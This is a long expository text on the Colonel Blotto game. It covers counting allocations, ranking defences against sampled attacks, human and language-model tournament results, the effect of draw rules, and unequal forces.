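This is also the number of pairs of defending troops that share a field. For (1,2,3) it is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, and for (0,0,6) it is 15. Moving a troop from a field with a troops to a field with b removes a − 1 pairs and creates b, so the move helps the defence whenever a is at least b + 2. Repeating such moves always leads to an even split, so an even split survives the most attacks. This holds for any number of troops, as long as both sides have the same number.

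With A = 5, the attacker has one fewer spare troop, so the number of ways to take every field except k falls to C(xₖ − 1, 2), or zero if xₖ is below 3. Each garrison in (2,2,2) has only 2 troops, so no attack defeats it.

### When every defence has the same worst case

Against five attackers, the even split (2,2,2) has the best worst case, because it guarantees two fields and every other type guarantees only one. The other six types tie on this measure, even though only one attack defeats (1,2,3) and ten defeat (0,0,6).

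Against six attackers, all seven types of defence guarantee one field, so the defender needs another criterion to choose among them. The obvious one is the share of attacks survived, which is highest for (2,2,2), at 25 out of 28.

*The Colonel Blotto game* (Heller, 2026) publishes a program that ranks allocations by how often they beat an opponent who is equally likely to choose any allocation. In its example, each side divides ten troops among three fields, which gives 66 possible allocations, and a drawn field counts as half a win for each side. Heller finds that balanced allocations do better than concentrated ones. For example, (4,3,3) wins a majority of fields outright against 33 of the 66 allocations, compared with only 17 for (8,1,1).

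A share of attacks is a probability only if the attacker picks all attacks equally often, and few attackers do. Even the meaning of "equally often" can change the ranking. Suppose the attacker with six troops first picks one of the seven types, each with probability 1/7, and then shuffles it across the fields. The type (3,3,0) now comes up with probability 1/7 instead of 3/28, and it always defeats (2,2,2). The even split therefore keeps a majority with probability 6/7, or about 0.86. The defence (1,2,3) loses its majority to one in six orderings of (1,2,3), one in three of (0,2,4) and one in three of (0,3,3), so it keeps a majority with probability

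1 − (1/6 + 1/3 + 1/3)/7 = 37/42

which is about 0.88. Both ways of attacking at random look neutral, but they favour different defences.

The ranking can also depend on the defender's aim. Against five attackers, (0,3,3) keeps a majority of fields against 19 attacks and (1,1,4) against 18. If the defender instead wants to keep as many fields as possible on average, the two defences tie at exactly two, because (1,1,4) keeps all three fields against one more attack than (0,3,3) does. Against six attackers, both aims give the same ranking, because every defence has the same 1 in 28 chance of keeping all three fields.

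A defence that survives most attacks can still fail against an opponent who can respond to it. The even split keeps a majority 89% of the time against an attacker who picks among the 28 attacks at random, but never against one who knows the defender will use it. The best secret mixture from the previous section keeps a majority only 73% of the time, but does so against every attacker.

### The danger of testing only some attacks

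In a large game, a planner may test each defence against a sample of attacks. This is risky if the planner wants to find the worst case, because the sample may omit the one attack that causes it.

Take the defence (1,2,3) against five attackers, where only (2,3,0) defeats it. If the planner draws ten of the 21 attacks without repeats, the sample misses (2,3,0) with probability 11/21, or about 52%. The defence then has a perfect record and looks as safe as (2,2,2). For (0,3,3), which two attacks defeat, the probability of missing both is

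(11/21) × (10/20) = 11/42

or about 26%.

The chance of including a particular attack rises slowly as the sample grows. To have at least a 95% chance of including (2,3,0), the planner must draw 20 of the 21 attacks. If the draws are independent, so that attacks can repeat, the planner needs 62 draws. In a game with 4.26 trillion attacks, a sample of a million has less than one chance in four million of including any particular attack.

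Testing a defence against only a sample of attacks can make it look safer than it is, but never less safe. A planner who ranks many defences this way will also tend to pick those whose weaknesses the sample missed.

Sampling works much better for estimating the share of attacks survived. With 1,000 independent draws, the estimate is usually within about three percentage points of the true share, however many attacks there are. The planner must draw so that every attack is equally likely, for example by choosing the places of the dividers at random. Sending each troop to a random field produces too many even attacks. With six troops on three fields, it gives (2,2,2) about 12% of the time, compared with 1 time in 28, or under 4%, when all attacks are equally likely.

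Using a sample of real opponents also makes the ranking depend on their habits. If every attacker plays (3,3,0) in shuffled order, (2,2,2) always loses its majority and (0,3,3) never does, although (2,2,2) survives more of the 28 attacks. Suppose instead that a fraction f of attackers play shuffled (3,3,0) and the rest choose at random from all 28 attacks. The best defence is then (2,2,2) if f is below about 5%, (1,2,3) if f is between about 5% and 18%, and (0,3,3) if f is higher.

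### How people divide their troops

*Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) reports one of the largest samples of human play. Each participant divided 120 troops among six equal fields and played that one allocation against all the others in the tournament. Neither side scored for a drawn field, and the participant with the highest average score won. The participants were 4,605 game theory students from 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*, and the organisers ranked the two groups separately.

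The table shows some of the most popular allocations, counting all orderings together.

| Garrisons | Share of students | Fields won, students | Fields won, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on every field | 11.4% | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| 30 on four fields | 11.2% | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| 120 on one field | 4.7% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40 on three fields | 4.1% | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| 24 on five fields | 2.8% | 3.12 | 2.94 |
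| 30, 30, 29, 29, 1 and 1 | 2.2% | 3.27 | 3.18 |

The even split, which survives the most attacks in the running example, did badly in both tournaments. Many participants expected it and concentrated their troops on four or five fields to beat it.

The same allocation won both tournaments, although two different people submitted it:

(2,31,31,31,23,2)

This division won an average of 3.83 fields against the students and 3.77 against the readers. Its garrisons of 31 beat the popular garrisons of 30, and its garrisons of 2 won fields that opponents left empty or held with one troop. The winning reader explained that the plan was to surrender two fields, "but not so easily".

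The winner also benefited from the order of its garrisons. Although the fields were identical, students left the last field empty 22% of the time and each of the two middle fields only 11% of the time, so weak garrisons won more often on the outer fields than they would have in the middle. A program that ranks defences against people should keep every ordering, because reducing them to types is safe only if the attacks treat all fields alike.

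Arad and Rubinstein then looked for unsubmitted allocations that would have done better. They found none against the students, but (3,2,31,31,31,22) would have scored slightly more against the readers than the winner did.

Allocations that won within one class also did well against all the students, because students in different countries made similar choices. In the eleven largest classes, which had at least 60 participants each, the winning allocations all had four strong fields and avoided multiples of ten. Against all the students, they won between 3.60 and 3.76 fields on average, not far below the overall winner.

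None of this gives the winning allocation a better guarantee. An attacker who knew it in advance could take five of its six fields with 94 troops and have 26 left over. The simulated learning in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* produced yet another ranking, in which the even split ended up as the most likely allocation and the one that won both tournaments came 272nd.

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) tested the same allocations against different groups of opponents. In their 2025 tournaments, players divided 100 campaign trips among nine equal states, and whoever won more states won the match. The first tournament had 205 human entries, the second added some entries from language models, and the third had 207 entries from people and 207 from language models.

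The allocation (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13) won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the third. The average results of other human entries changed much more, depending on how many states they contested strongly.

| States with more than 11 trips | States won per match, people only | States won per match, third tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 3.98 |
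| 4 | 4.76 | 4.54 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 4.86 |
| 6 | 4.57 | 5.20 |
| 7 | 4.47 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 4.36 | 5.62 |

Entries with four strong states won the most states on average against people alone, but entries with eight did so in the third tournament. This is probably because 27% of the language models' entries had just one state above 11 trips, including the near-even split of 12 trips to one state and 11 to each of the others. An entry that gives up one state and sends 12 trips to each of the other eight can win or draw all eight against that split. The figures for eight strong states come from only about three human entries, but the results for six and seven changed in the same direction.

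Entries that won many states on average did not necessarily win many matches. An entry with eight moderately strong states can easily beat a near-even split but lose narrowly to an opponent with five stronger ones. Dagaev and colleagues found that only entries with five strong states earned significantly more match points than entries with one strong state in all three tournaments. The difference was 34 to 44 points. The successful entries also kept a few trips in the four weaker states.

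### The castle contests

The website FiveThirtyEight ran a series of Blotto contests in its puzzle column, the Riddler. DataHub's *Riddler* lists five of them. In the standard version, each player divides 100 soldiers among ten castles worth 1 to 10 points, and the players split the points for a drawn castle. The castles total 55 points, so 28 points win the war. Each entry fights every other entry, and the one that wins the most wars wins the contest.

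The first contest, in February 2017, had 1,349 valid entries. FiveThirtyEight published them before the second contest in May, so players could prepare against a known set of opponents. The fivethirtyeight R package, which republishes the data, contains 932 submissions for that second contest. Vince Vatter won with

(0,1,2,16,21,3,2,1,32,22)

R-bloggers' *Who Survives Riddler Nation?* reports that this entry's official record was 751 wins, 175 losses and 5 ties. The entry sends 91 soldiers to castles 4, 5, 9 and 10, which are together worth 28 points.

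The other nine soldiers mattered too. A copy of the data on R-universe, a site for software packages, includes an entry designed with integer programming, a method for optimising whole-number choices, to do well against the previous contest. The entry, (0,0,0,16,21,0,0,0,36,27), targets the same four castles and leaves the rest empty. It beats Vatter's entry at castles 9 and 10 and draws at castles 1, 4 and 5. But Vatter's nine soldiers take the other five castles unopposed and win the war by 31 points to 24. As in Arad and Rubinstein's tournaments, very small garrisons were valuable because so many opponents left fields empty.

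Preparing for the first contest's entries did not guarantee success in the second. R-bloggers tested the valid second-contest entries against the first contest's field, and the best of them won 1,238 of 1,349 wars, or 92%. The winner of the first contest had won only 84%, according to a player's note in the R-universe data. The five second-contest entries that did best against the old field would have won the first contest, but they were well behind the leaders in the second. They appear around rows 300 to 400 of the 902 valid entries, in a file whose first five rows hold the five best records.

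Players changed their habits between the two contests. The R-bloggers article found five distinct groups of similar entries in the first contest, while 735 of the 902 valid entries in the second fell into a single group. Its author had prepared for the second contest by simulating a population of warlords, starting with the first contest's entries, in which winners multiplied and losers died out. The resulting entry won 59% of its wars in the second contest, up from 48% for the author's intuitive entry in the first. When the author repeated the simulation, the surviving allocations had 469 wins, 508 losses and 23 ties against random entries from the second contest.

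In RotoValue's *Fighting the Last War*, another player describes a brute-force program written to test all 4.26 trillion allocations, in order, against the nearly 1,400 entries from the first contest. After a week it had covered about six billion, or 0.14%, and had already found a few that did better than the old winner. At that rate the full search would have taken more than 13 years, although the player later realised that compiling the code with optimisation would have made it far faster. Optimisation cut the running time of a separate program, which only counted the allocations, from about eight hours to under ten minutes.

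To speed up the search, RotoValue also tested allocations against only the 179 entries that had won at least 70% of their wars. Many allocations beat all 179. Those checked against the full set did not also beat all the weaker, more varied entries, and none did better than the best allocation from the slower search.

Winning a contest is also weak evidence of how well an allocation would do once opponents know it. An attacker who expected Vatter's entry could beat it with only 29 soldiers by taking castles 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, which are worth 28 points. *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, by Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which people played repeatedly for a majority of the total value. Subjects whose choices were harder to predict did better than those who tended to play similar allocations twice in a row.

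### Replacing the list of attacks

Scoring every pair in the castle game would mean about 1.8 × 10²⁵ comparisons. A computer that made a billion of them a second would need more than 500 million years. Most of this work is unnecessary if the defender wants only the guarantee, which depends on the attacker's best reply alone. The inner loop of the program becomes a single calculation:

worst[x] = total value of the fields − value taken by the best reply to x

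In the castle game, the knapsack method from the section on single allocations finds that reply with a table of about 1,000 entries instead of a list of 4.26 trillion attacks.

A similar table can find the exact share of attacks survived. Let N(i, b, k) be the number of ways to send b attackers to the first i fields so that they take exactly k of them. If the attacker sends s troops to field i, it takes the field only when s is greater than xᵢ. So

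N(i, b, k) = the sum of N(i − 1, b − s, k) over s from 0 to xᵢ, plus the sum of N(i − 1, b − s, k − 1) over s from xᵢ + 1 to b

where s never exceeds b. The calculation starts with one way to send no troops to no fields. For the defence (1,2,3) and six attackers, it finds 1 attack that takes no fields, 23 that take one and 4 that take two, which add up to 28. If the fields differ in value, k can stand for the value taken instead of the number of fields.

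The same approach finds the best allocation against a known group of opponents, provided that the score is the average number of fields won. Arad and Rubinstein remark that the best response to even a few possible allocations is enormously difficult for a player to calculate. A computer can build it one field at a time, as in Lee's version of fictitious play. Let fᵢ(s) be the share of opponents who send fewer than s troops to field i, and let B(i, b) be the highest average that b troops can win on the first i fields. Then

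B(i, b) = the maximum over s of [B(i − 1, b − s) + fᵢ(s)]

For 120 troops and six fields, this takes about 44,000 steps, whereas testing every allocation would mean checking more than 234 million. The method doesn't work directly for the castle contests, where players count wars won instead of points. The value of winning one castle then depends on which others the player wins against the same opponent, so the computer can't add up the averages for separate castles.

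These calculations remove the list of attacks but leave the list of defences. A planner who wants the pure maximin allocation can avoid going through that list one by one by building up a short list of dangerous attacks:

1. Start with any one attack.
2. Find the defence with the highest worst result against the attacks on the list.
3. Calculate the attacker's best reply to that defence.
4. If the reply leaves the defender with less than any attack on the list does, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

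The worst result in step 2 is never below the highest possible guarantee, because the defence has fewer attacks to withstand. The result in step 3 is the defence's true guarantee, so it can't exceed the highest possible guarantee. When the two results are equal, the defence must be a pure maximin allocation. The process ends because each return to step 2 adds a new attack to the list and the number of attacks is finite.

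In the running example with five attackers, the planner might begin with the attack (5,0,0). The defence (5,1,0) keeps all three fields against it, but the reply (0,3,2) takes two. No defence can keep every field against both attacks, because that would require at least 5, 3 and 2 troops on the three fields. The best a defence can do against both is to keep two fields, which (2,2,2) and (1,2,3) each achieve. If the program picks (2,2,2), even the best reply leaves it with two fields, so the search ends after listing two of the 21 attacks. If it picks (1,2,3), the reply (2,3,0) leaves only one field, so the program adds that attack to the list and continues.

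In larger games step 2 can itself be slow, since the defender's problem is NP-hard when the fields differ in value. The search stops at the first defence with the highest guarantee and doesn't rank the others that share it. Against six attackers, (0,0,6) and (2,2,2) share the highest guarantee, so the search could stop at either. To choose between them, the planner would still need to count the attacks each survives or know something about the opponent.

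## How do draws change the answer?

The defender in the running example keeps every field where the numbers match. Mott and colleagues use this rule in their model because each defending soldier can capture one attacker, and the attacker wins a field only if at least one attacker gets through. Other conflicts need different rules for draws. Two candidates who campaign equally hard in a district might each expect half of its votes. A garrison that must outnumber raiders to drive them off loses its post when the numbers are equal.

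A drawn field can go to the defender, go to the attacker, or be split so that each side scores half. Published solutions don't all use the same rule. According to *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019), Roberson's 2006 solution gives a drawn field to one particular player, while Ahmadinejad and colleagues divide it equally.

With whole troops, a draw rule works like a small head start. Paarporn and Marden describe contests in which one side has a home advantage. The defender holds field i when

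xᵢ + pᵢ ≥ yᵢ

where pᵢ measures the advantage. If pᵢ is 0, the defender keeps draws. If pᵢ is −1, the defender needs at least one troop more than the attacker, so the attacker takes draws. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) interprets such a number as the difference between forces already in place before the game begins, which don't count towards either side's troop limit. Switching from the first rule to the last is therefore like removing one defender from every field.

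### Drawn fields and drawn wars

A war is drawn if both sides finish with the same number of fields. If one side always gets the drawn fields, a war over three fields must have a winner. If the sides split them, the war can be drawn, because each side can win one field and share the third, so both finish with 1.5.

The even split (2,2,2) shows how much the rule matters. The table gives the result of the war after the attacker's best reply.

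| Attacker's troops | Defender keeps draws | Sides split draws | Attacker takes draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | defender wins | defender wins | defender wins |
| 4 | defender wins | defender wins | attacker wins |
| 5 | defender wins | drawn war | attacker wins |
| 6 | attacker wins | attacker wins | attacker wins |

If the defender keeps drawn fields, an attacker needs three troops to take one field and six to take two. If the attacker takes drawn fields, it needs only two troops per field, so it can take two fields with four troops by playing (2,2,0). If the sides split drawn fields, five troops are enough for the attacker to draw the war but not to win it. The attack (3,2,0) wins the first field, splits the second and loses the third.

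When the attacker wins draws, it needs one fewer troop to take each field. The defender can offset this by adding one troop to every garrison. To be majority-safe against six attackers on three fields, the defender needs eight troops if it wins draws and 11, for example (4,4,3), if the attacker does. If the sides split draws, eight troops placed as (3,3,2) are enough to avoid losing the war, and nine placed as (3,3,3) are enough to win it.

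The change matters less in larger games. Holding six of ten fields against 100 attackers takes 196 troops if the defender keeps draws and 206 if the attacker takes them. The increase is again one troop per field, but that is only about 5% of the defender's force.

As in the castle contests, a defender who cares only about winning the war cannot add up the results from each field. In *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions*, Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński compute equilibria for games with equal fields and scoring rules of this kind. They extend Hart's idea of shuffling garrisons across the fields, which reduces the number of strategies by an exponential factor.

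### How the rule changes the value of secrecy

With six troops on each side and three fields, the defender can expect to win 1.8 fields if it keeps drawn fields, 1.5 if the sides split them and 1.2 if the attacker takes them. The mixture that achieves 1.8 is optimal under all three rules. It puts 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 troops on each field equally often, so an attacking force of any of these sizes has a 1/5 chance of a draw.

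If the attacker takes draws, a force of s troops takes a field with probability (s + 1)/5 instead of s/5, as long as s is at most 4. The defender's expected loss is then at most

(6 + 3)/5 = 9/5

and it keeps at least 1.2 fields on average. The attacker can use the same mixture to hold the defender to 1.2. A garrison of t troops now keeps its field only against a smaller force, which has a probability of at most t/5, and the three garrisons total six. When the sides split draws, the game treats them identically, so each must expect 1.5 fields.

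For equal forces of D troops on n fields, where n divides 2D and both sides can produce the even spread, the expected number of draws when both use it is

n²/(2D + n)

The value of the game on n fields is n/2 when the sides split draws. If the defender keeps drawn fields, its result rises by half the expected number of draws, and if it loses them, its result falls by the same amount. With 100 troops on ten fields, the value is about 5.24 when the defender keeps draws, 5 when the sides split them and 4.76 when the defender loses them.

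The draw rule also matters when the attacker can see the defender's troops. If the attacker takes drawn fields, it can copy any allocation of the defender's six troops and take all three fields. If the sides split drawn fields, copying takes only 1.5 fields, so the attacker does better by winning two fields outright, which it can do against any of the 28 possible allocations.

| Rule for a drawn field | Best open guarantee | Value with secret randomisation | Gain from secrecy |
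|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps it | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Sides split it | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacker takes it | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With two fields, whether secrecy has any value depends on the draw rule. Suppose each side has N troops, where N is at least 1. If the attacker sends more troops than the defender to one field, it must send fewer to the other. Each side therefore wins one field unless the allocations match, in which case both fields are drawn.

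The defender has N + 1 allocations. Against any attack, N of them keep exactly one field, and the one that matches the attack keeps two, one or no fields, depending on the rule for draws. If either side chooses uniformly at random, the allocations match with probability 1/(N + 1) whatever the other side does, so the following values are exact.

| Rule for a drawn field | Best open guarantee | Value with secret randomisation | Gain from secrecy |
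|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps it | 1 | 1 + 1/(N + 1) | 1/(N + 1) |
| Sides split it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker takes it | 0 | 1 − 1/(N + 1) | N/(N + 1) |

With N = 2, the values are 4/3, 1 and 2/3. With 99 troops on each side, they are 1.01, 1 and 0.99, so the rule for draws matters little to a defender who can hide its allocation. For an open defence, the rule still makes a difference of a whole field.

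Secrecy helps the defender under both one-sided rules, but for opposite reasons. If the defender keeps draws, it wants to match the attack, and hiding its choice stops the attacker from avoiding a match. If the attacker takes draws, the defender wants to avoid a match, and hiding its choice stops the attacker from copying it. When the sides split draws, a match is worth the same as any other result, and every allocation guarantees one field even if the attacker sees it.

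### When a draw is worth something else

Under all three rules, the two sides' scores add up to the number of fields. In Arad and Rubinstein's tournaments, the total could be lower because a drawn field scored nothing for either player. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* covers a range of draw rules with a single number α. Each side scores α/2 for a drawn field, so α = 1 splits the point, α = 0 gives the tournament rule and α = 2 gives both sides a full point.

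Von Neumann's theorem applies only at α = 1, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. But Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski show that the even spread remains an equilibrium for every α from 0 to 2 when forces are equal and n divides D. Against an opponent who uses the spread, every garrison size from 0 to 2D/n has the same chance of a draw. Changing α therefore shifts the expected score of each size by the same amount and gives neither side a reason to prefer a different one.

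A player could still avoid draws on a field by sending one troop more than the opponent ever sends, but would gain nothing from it. With six troops on three fields and α = 0, a fifth troop on a field wins in the 1/5 of cases that would otherwise be draws, but taking it from another field lowers the chance of winning there by 1/5. A higher α makes draws worth more, so there is even less reason to avoid them.

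When both sides use the even spread, each expects

n(2D + αn)/(4D + 2n)

fields. In the running example this gives 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 for α = 0, 1 and 2. These match the defender's values under the three earlier rules, but the attacker's results are different. At α = 0 the attacker also expects only 1.2 fields, and the other 0.6 go to nobody.

When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, their expected payoffs can also differ between equilibria. With four fields, eight troops on each side and α = 0, each player expects to win 1.6 fields if both use the even spread from 0 to 4. But one side could instead choose equally between (1,3,1,3) and (3,1,3,1), while the other chooses equally among (0,4,0,4), (2,2,2,2) and (4,0,4,0). The first side then has only odd garrisons and the second only even ones, so no field is ever drawn. Each expects to win two fields, and neither can do better by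 changing alone.

This arrangement stops being an equilibrium when α rises above 1, because each side then gains by switching to numbers that can produce draws. If both sides use only even numbers, or both use only odd ones, the equilibrium fails when α falls below 1. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that, for an even number of fields, only strategies with the full even spread remain equilibrium strategies for all values of α close to 1. A player unsure exactly how much a draw counts therefore has a reason to choose that spread from the very large set of equilibria.

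If draws are worth enough, players don't need to keep their allocations secret. When α is at least 2(n − 1)/n, which is 4/3 for three fields, it is an equilibrium for both players to use the same allocation, whatever that allocation is. Each player then scores at least n − 1. A player who switches to a different allocation must lose at least one field, and so cannot score more.

The rule for draws can also make some allocations pointless. In the running example, a defender who keeps draws cannot rule out any of the 28 allocations. If the sides split draws, (4,1,1) never does worse than (6,0,0). Six troops do better than four on the first field only if the attacker sends at least four there. That leaves at most two attackers for the other fields, where the two single defenders gain at least as much as the defender loses on the first. Against the attack (6,0,0), for example, the defence (4,1,1)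 keeps two fields, while (6,0,0) keeps 1.5.

### Three numbers in order

In a popular pencil-and-paper version of Blotto, each player secretly writes three positive whole numbers in non-decreasing order, and both lists must have the same total. The players compare their first numbers, then their second, then their third. A player whose number is higher in two of these comparisons wins, and equal numbers count for neither player.

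For a total of 12, the list (2,4,6) never loses. There are three ways to beat it, and each needs a total of 13.

| Numbers to beat | Cheapest list against (2,4,6) | Cheapest list against (a,b,c) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | (3,5,5) | (a + 1, b + 1, b + 1) |
| First and third | (3,3,7) | (a + 1, a + 1, c + 1) |
| Second and third | (1,5,7) | (1, b + 1, c + 1) |

The order requirement makes (2,4,6) harder to beat. In ordinary Blotto, an opponent with 12 troops could take the first two fields with (3,5,4). Here the third number cannot be smaller than the second, so taking those two fields requires at least 13 troops.

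There are 12 possible lists with a total of 12. (2,4,6) beats three of them, (1,1,10), (1,2,9) and (1,3,8), and draws with the other nine, including itself. In each of the eight draws against a different list, each player has one higher number and the remaining pair is equal. A rule that awarded equal numbers to one player would therefore decide all nine draws in that player's favour.

No list is unbeatable for a total above 12. To prove this, let (a,b,c) be an unbeatable list with total S = a + b + c. Every list in the right-hand column of the table must then cost at least S + 1. If one cost S or less, the opponent could add any unused amount to its third number and still win. The three conditions are

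a + 2b + 3 ≥ a + b + c + 1, so c ≤ b + 2

2a + c + 3 ≥ a + b + c + 1, so b ≤ a + 2

b + c + 3 ≥ a + b + c + 1, so a ≤ 2

Together they give a ≤ 2, b ≤ 4 and c ≤ 6, so the total is at most 12, and (2,4,6) is the only unbeatable list with that total.

A player with a total of 13 has to randomise. The known solution is to choose (1,5,7), (3,3,7) or (3,5,5) with equal probability. These are the three lists that beat (2,4,6) with the fewest troops. Any two of them draw, and an opponent can beat each one alone, but no list beats the mixture on average. For example, (1,6,6) beats (3,5,5), loses to (3,3,7) and draws with (1,5,7). Of the 14 possible lists with this total, seven win as often as they lose against the mixture, and the other seven lose more often.

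Allowing zeros lowers this limit. The smallest list that beats the second and third numbers then starts with 0 instead of 1, which tightens the last condition to a ≤ 1. The largest unbeatable list is now (1,3,5), with a total of 9. Math with Bad Drawings' *Blotto* (2026) requires whole numbers that total 10. If all three must be positive, (2,3,5) and (2,4,4) are unbeatable, so a player can reveal either list without risking a loss. If zeros are allowed, (0,4,6) beats the first and (0,5,5) beats the second, so every list can be beaten.

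### Do draws still matter when troops are divisible?

When troops come in smaller units, draws between randomised allocations become rarer. With six troops on each side and three fields, two players who use the even spread draw 0.6 fields on average. With 60 troops each they draw about 0.07, and with 600 about 0.007. The values under the three draw rules all approach 1.5 fields.

Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu (2017), in *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game*, study the ordered game with divisible forces, where players want to win as many fields as possible. They prove that when forces are equal and there are at least three fields, the probability of sending any exact number of troops to a field is zero in equilibrium. The chance of a draw is therefore zero, so the draw rule doesn't affect the equilibrium result.

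For three fields and a total of 12, their equilibrium draws the first number evenly from 0 to 4, the second from 2 to 6 and the third from 4 to 8. A player can do this by picking a random side of the triangle with corners (4,4,4), (0,6,6) and (2,2,8), then a random point on that side. Every point gives three numbers that are in the right order and add up to 12.

The averages of the three numbers are 2, 4 and 6, the same as the unbeatable whole-number list. But (2,4,6) is no longer safe as a fixed choice, because (2.1,4.1,5.8) beats its first two numbers with the same total. In the whole-number game, the opponent would have to exceed each of those two numbers by at least 1, and the total is too small to allow that.

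The draw rule still matters for any open defence, however finely the sides can divide their troops. An attacker with as many troops as the defender can copy the defence exactly and take every field if draws go to the attacker. If draws go to the defender, it cannot take every field, because it would need more troops than the defender has.

Dziubiński measures how much whole troops change the value when one side is stronger and draws count for neither side. The result is the average per field of the stronger side's wins minus its losses. Let the stronger side have S troops, the weaker side W, and let R be the remainder when n fields divide S. With divisible troops, the value is (S − W)/S as long as the weaker side is not too weak. With whole troops, if n does not divide S, W is even, and W lies between 2q and nq, where q is the whole part of S/n, the stronger side's value falls by

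(W/S) × R(n − R)/((S − R)(S + n − R))

The weaker side gains because the stronger side cannot divide its troops equally. With ten troops against eight on three fields, the value is 5/27, or about 0.185, instead of 0.2. Counting each draw as half a field, the weaker side expects to win about 1.22 fields instead of 1.2. With 100 troops against 80, the value falls by less than 0.0002. The value does not fall when n divides S, n and S are both odd or both even, and W is at least 2S/n − 2. For example, with nine troops against eight on three fields, the value is 1/9 whether or not the troops are divisible.

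Despite these small differences, Bichler and Ghosh show that rounding divisible resources to a fine grid and solving the resulting whole-number game can fail badly. In their example, the stronger player has one and a half times the weaker player's force, there are two equal fields, and the players split draws.

On the coarsest grid used, the stronger player has nine troops and the weaker player has six. Here the weaker player defends, choosing (0,6), (3,3) or (6,0) with equal probability. The table below shows how many fields three possible defences keep against each of the four allocations the attacker uses.

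| Attack | Probability | Defence (2,4) | Defence (3,3) | Defence (2.5,3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,7) | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (4,5) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6,3) | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (7,2) | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

No whole-number defence keeps more than 2/3 of a field on average against this mixture. The attacker cannot improve on the mixture either, so the two strategies form an exact equilibrium on the grid. The defender can raise its result to 5/6 by using half-troops, a gain of 1/6 of a field, or 1/12 of the total value.

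The defender gains by turning two possible draws into wins. To do this, it must outnumber two attackers on the first field and three on the second. Matching them takes five troops, so a defender with six divisible troops can split the extra one between the fields. With whole troops, it would need three on the first field and four on the second, or seven in all.

A finer grid doesn't help. If the attacker has 90 units and the defender 60, the corresponding attacks are (29,61), (31,59), (60,30) and (61,29). The defender can play (29.5,30.5) and gain the same 1/12. Although each unit is a much smaller share of the force, the defender still needs two whole units to win both close contests and has only one to spare.

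In this example, the defender's mixture remains safe when troops are divisible, because the attacker cannot gain by using fractions. But a planner who used the attacker's mixture from the grid would concede more than the whole-number solution predicts. Bichler and Ghosh note that a different equilibrium on the same grid, or a modified one, might avoid this loss, but finding one would require a separate construction and proof.

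## What changes when the two sides have different numbers of troops?

With the defender's six troops and three fields held fixed, the number of majority-safe allocations depends on A, the number of attackers. All 28 allocations are majority-safe when A = 1, and none is when A = 6.

To take two fields with the fewest troops, the attacker avoids the largest garrison. If that garrison has g troops, the other two have 6 − g between them, and the attacker needs two more than that, or 8 − g, to beat both. The allocation is majority-safe as long as A is less than 8 − g.

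| Attackers | Majority-safe allocations | Splits that drop out, in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | none |
| 2 | 25 | (6,0,0) |
| 3 | 19 | (5,1,0) |
| 4 | 10 | (4,2,0) and (4,1,1) |
| 5 | 1 | (3,3,0) and (3,2,1) |
| 6 | 0 | (2,2,2) |

Whether a split withstands every attack depends only on the size of its largest garrison. The splits (3,3,0) and (3,2,1) both fail against five attackers, even though only the first leaves a field empty. Most splits that withstand three attackers fail against five.

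### A fixed split or a secret mixture?

The attacker needs three troops to win each field of the even split (2,2,2). The split therefore holds three fields against up to two attacking troops, two against up to five, one against up to eight, and none against nine or more.

The defender can instead use the earlier secret mixture, in which each field is equally likely to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 troops. Against an attacker with A troops, the defender then holds at least 3 − A/5 fields on average. An attacker with 15 troops can take every field by sending five troops to each.

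| Attackers | Even split | 0-to-4 mixture | Best possible secret mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The fixed split is better against one or two attackers, the mixture is better against three or four, and the two defences tie at five. The mixture is better again from six to 14, and at 15 neither defence holds anything.

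The last column shows the value of the game. Matheson's *Preferential Strategies* (1966), a report on missile defence for the US Air Force, gives formulas for this value under the same rule for draws. The 0-to-4 mixture is optimal only when there are four to nine attackers.

Against three attackers, putting four troops on one field wastes one of them. The defender does better to play (3,3,0) or (3,2,1), each with probability 1/2 and in random order. Each field then has 0, 1 or 2 troops with probability 1/6 each and 3 troops with probability 1/2. Each attacker adds 1/6 of a field to the expected loss, so the defender keeps 2.5 fields on average.

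Against ten attackers, the defender sometimes needs to put more than four troops on a field. The best defence plays (5,1,0) with probability 2/5, (4,2,0) with probability 2/5 and (3,3,0) with probability 1/5, again in random order. It always leaves one field empty and keeps 16/15 fields on average. Against 11 to 15 attackers, the defender should also use (6,0,0), playing (6,0,0), (5,1,0) and (4,2,0) with probability 2/7 each and (3,3,0) with probability 1/7. This keeps an average of 2 − 2A/21 fields against A attackers. With 15 attackers that is 4/7 of a field, whereas the 0-to-4 mixture would lose every field.

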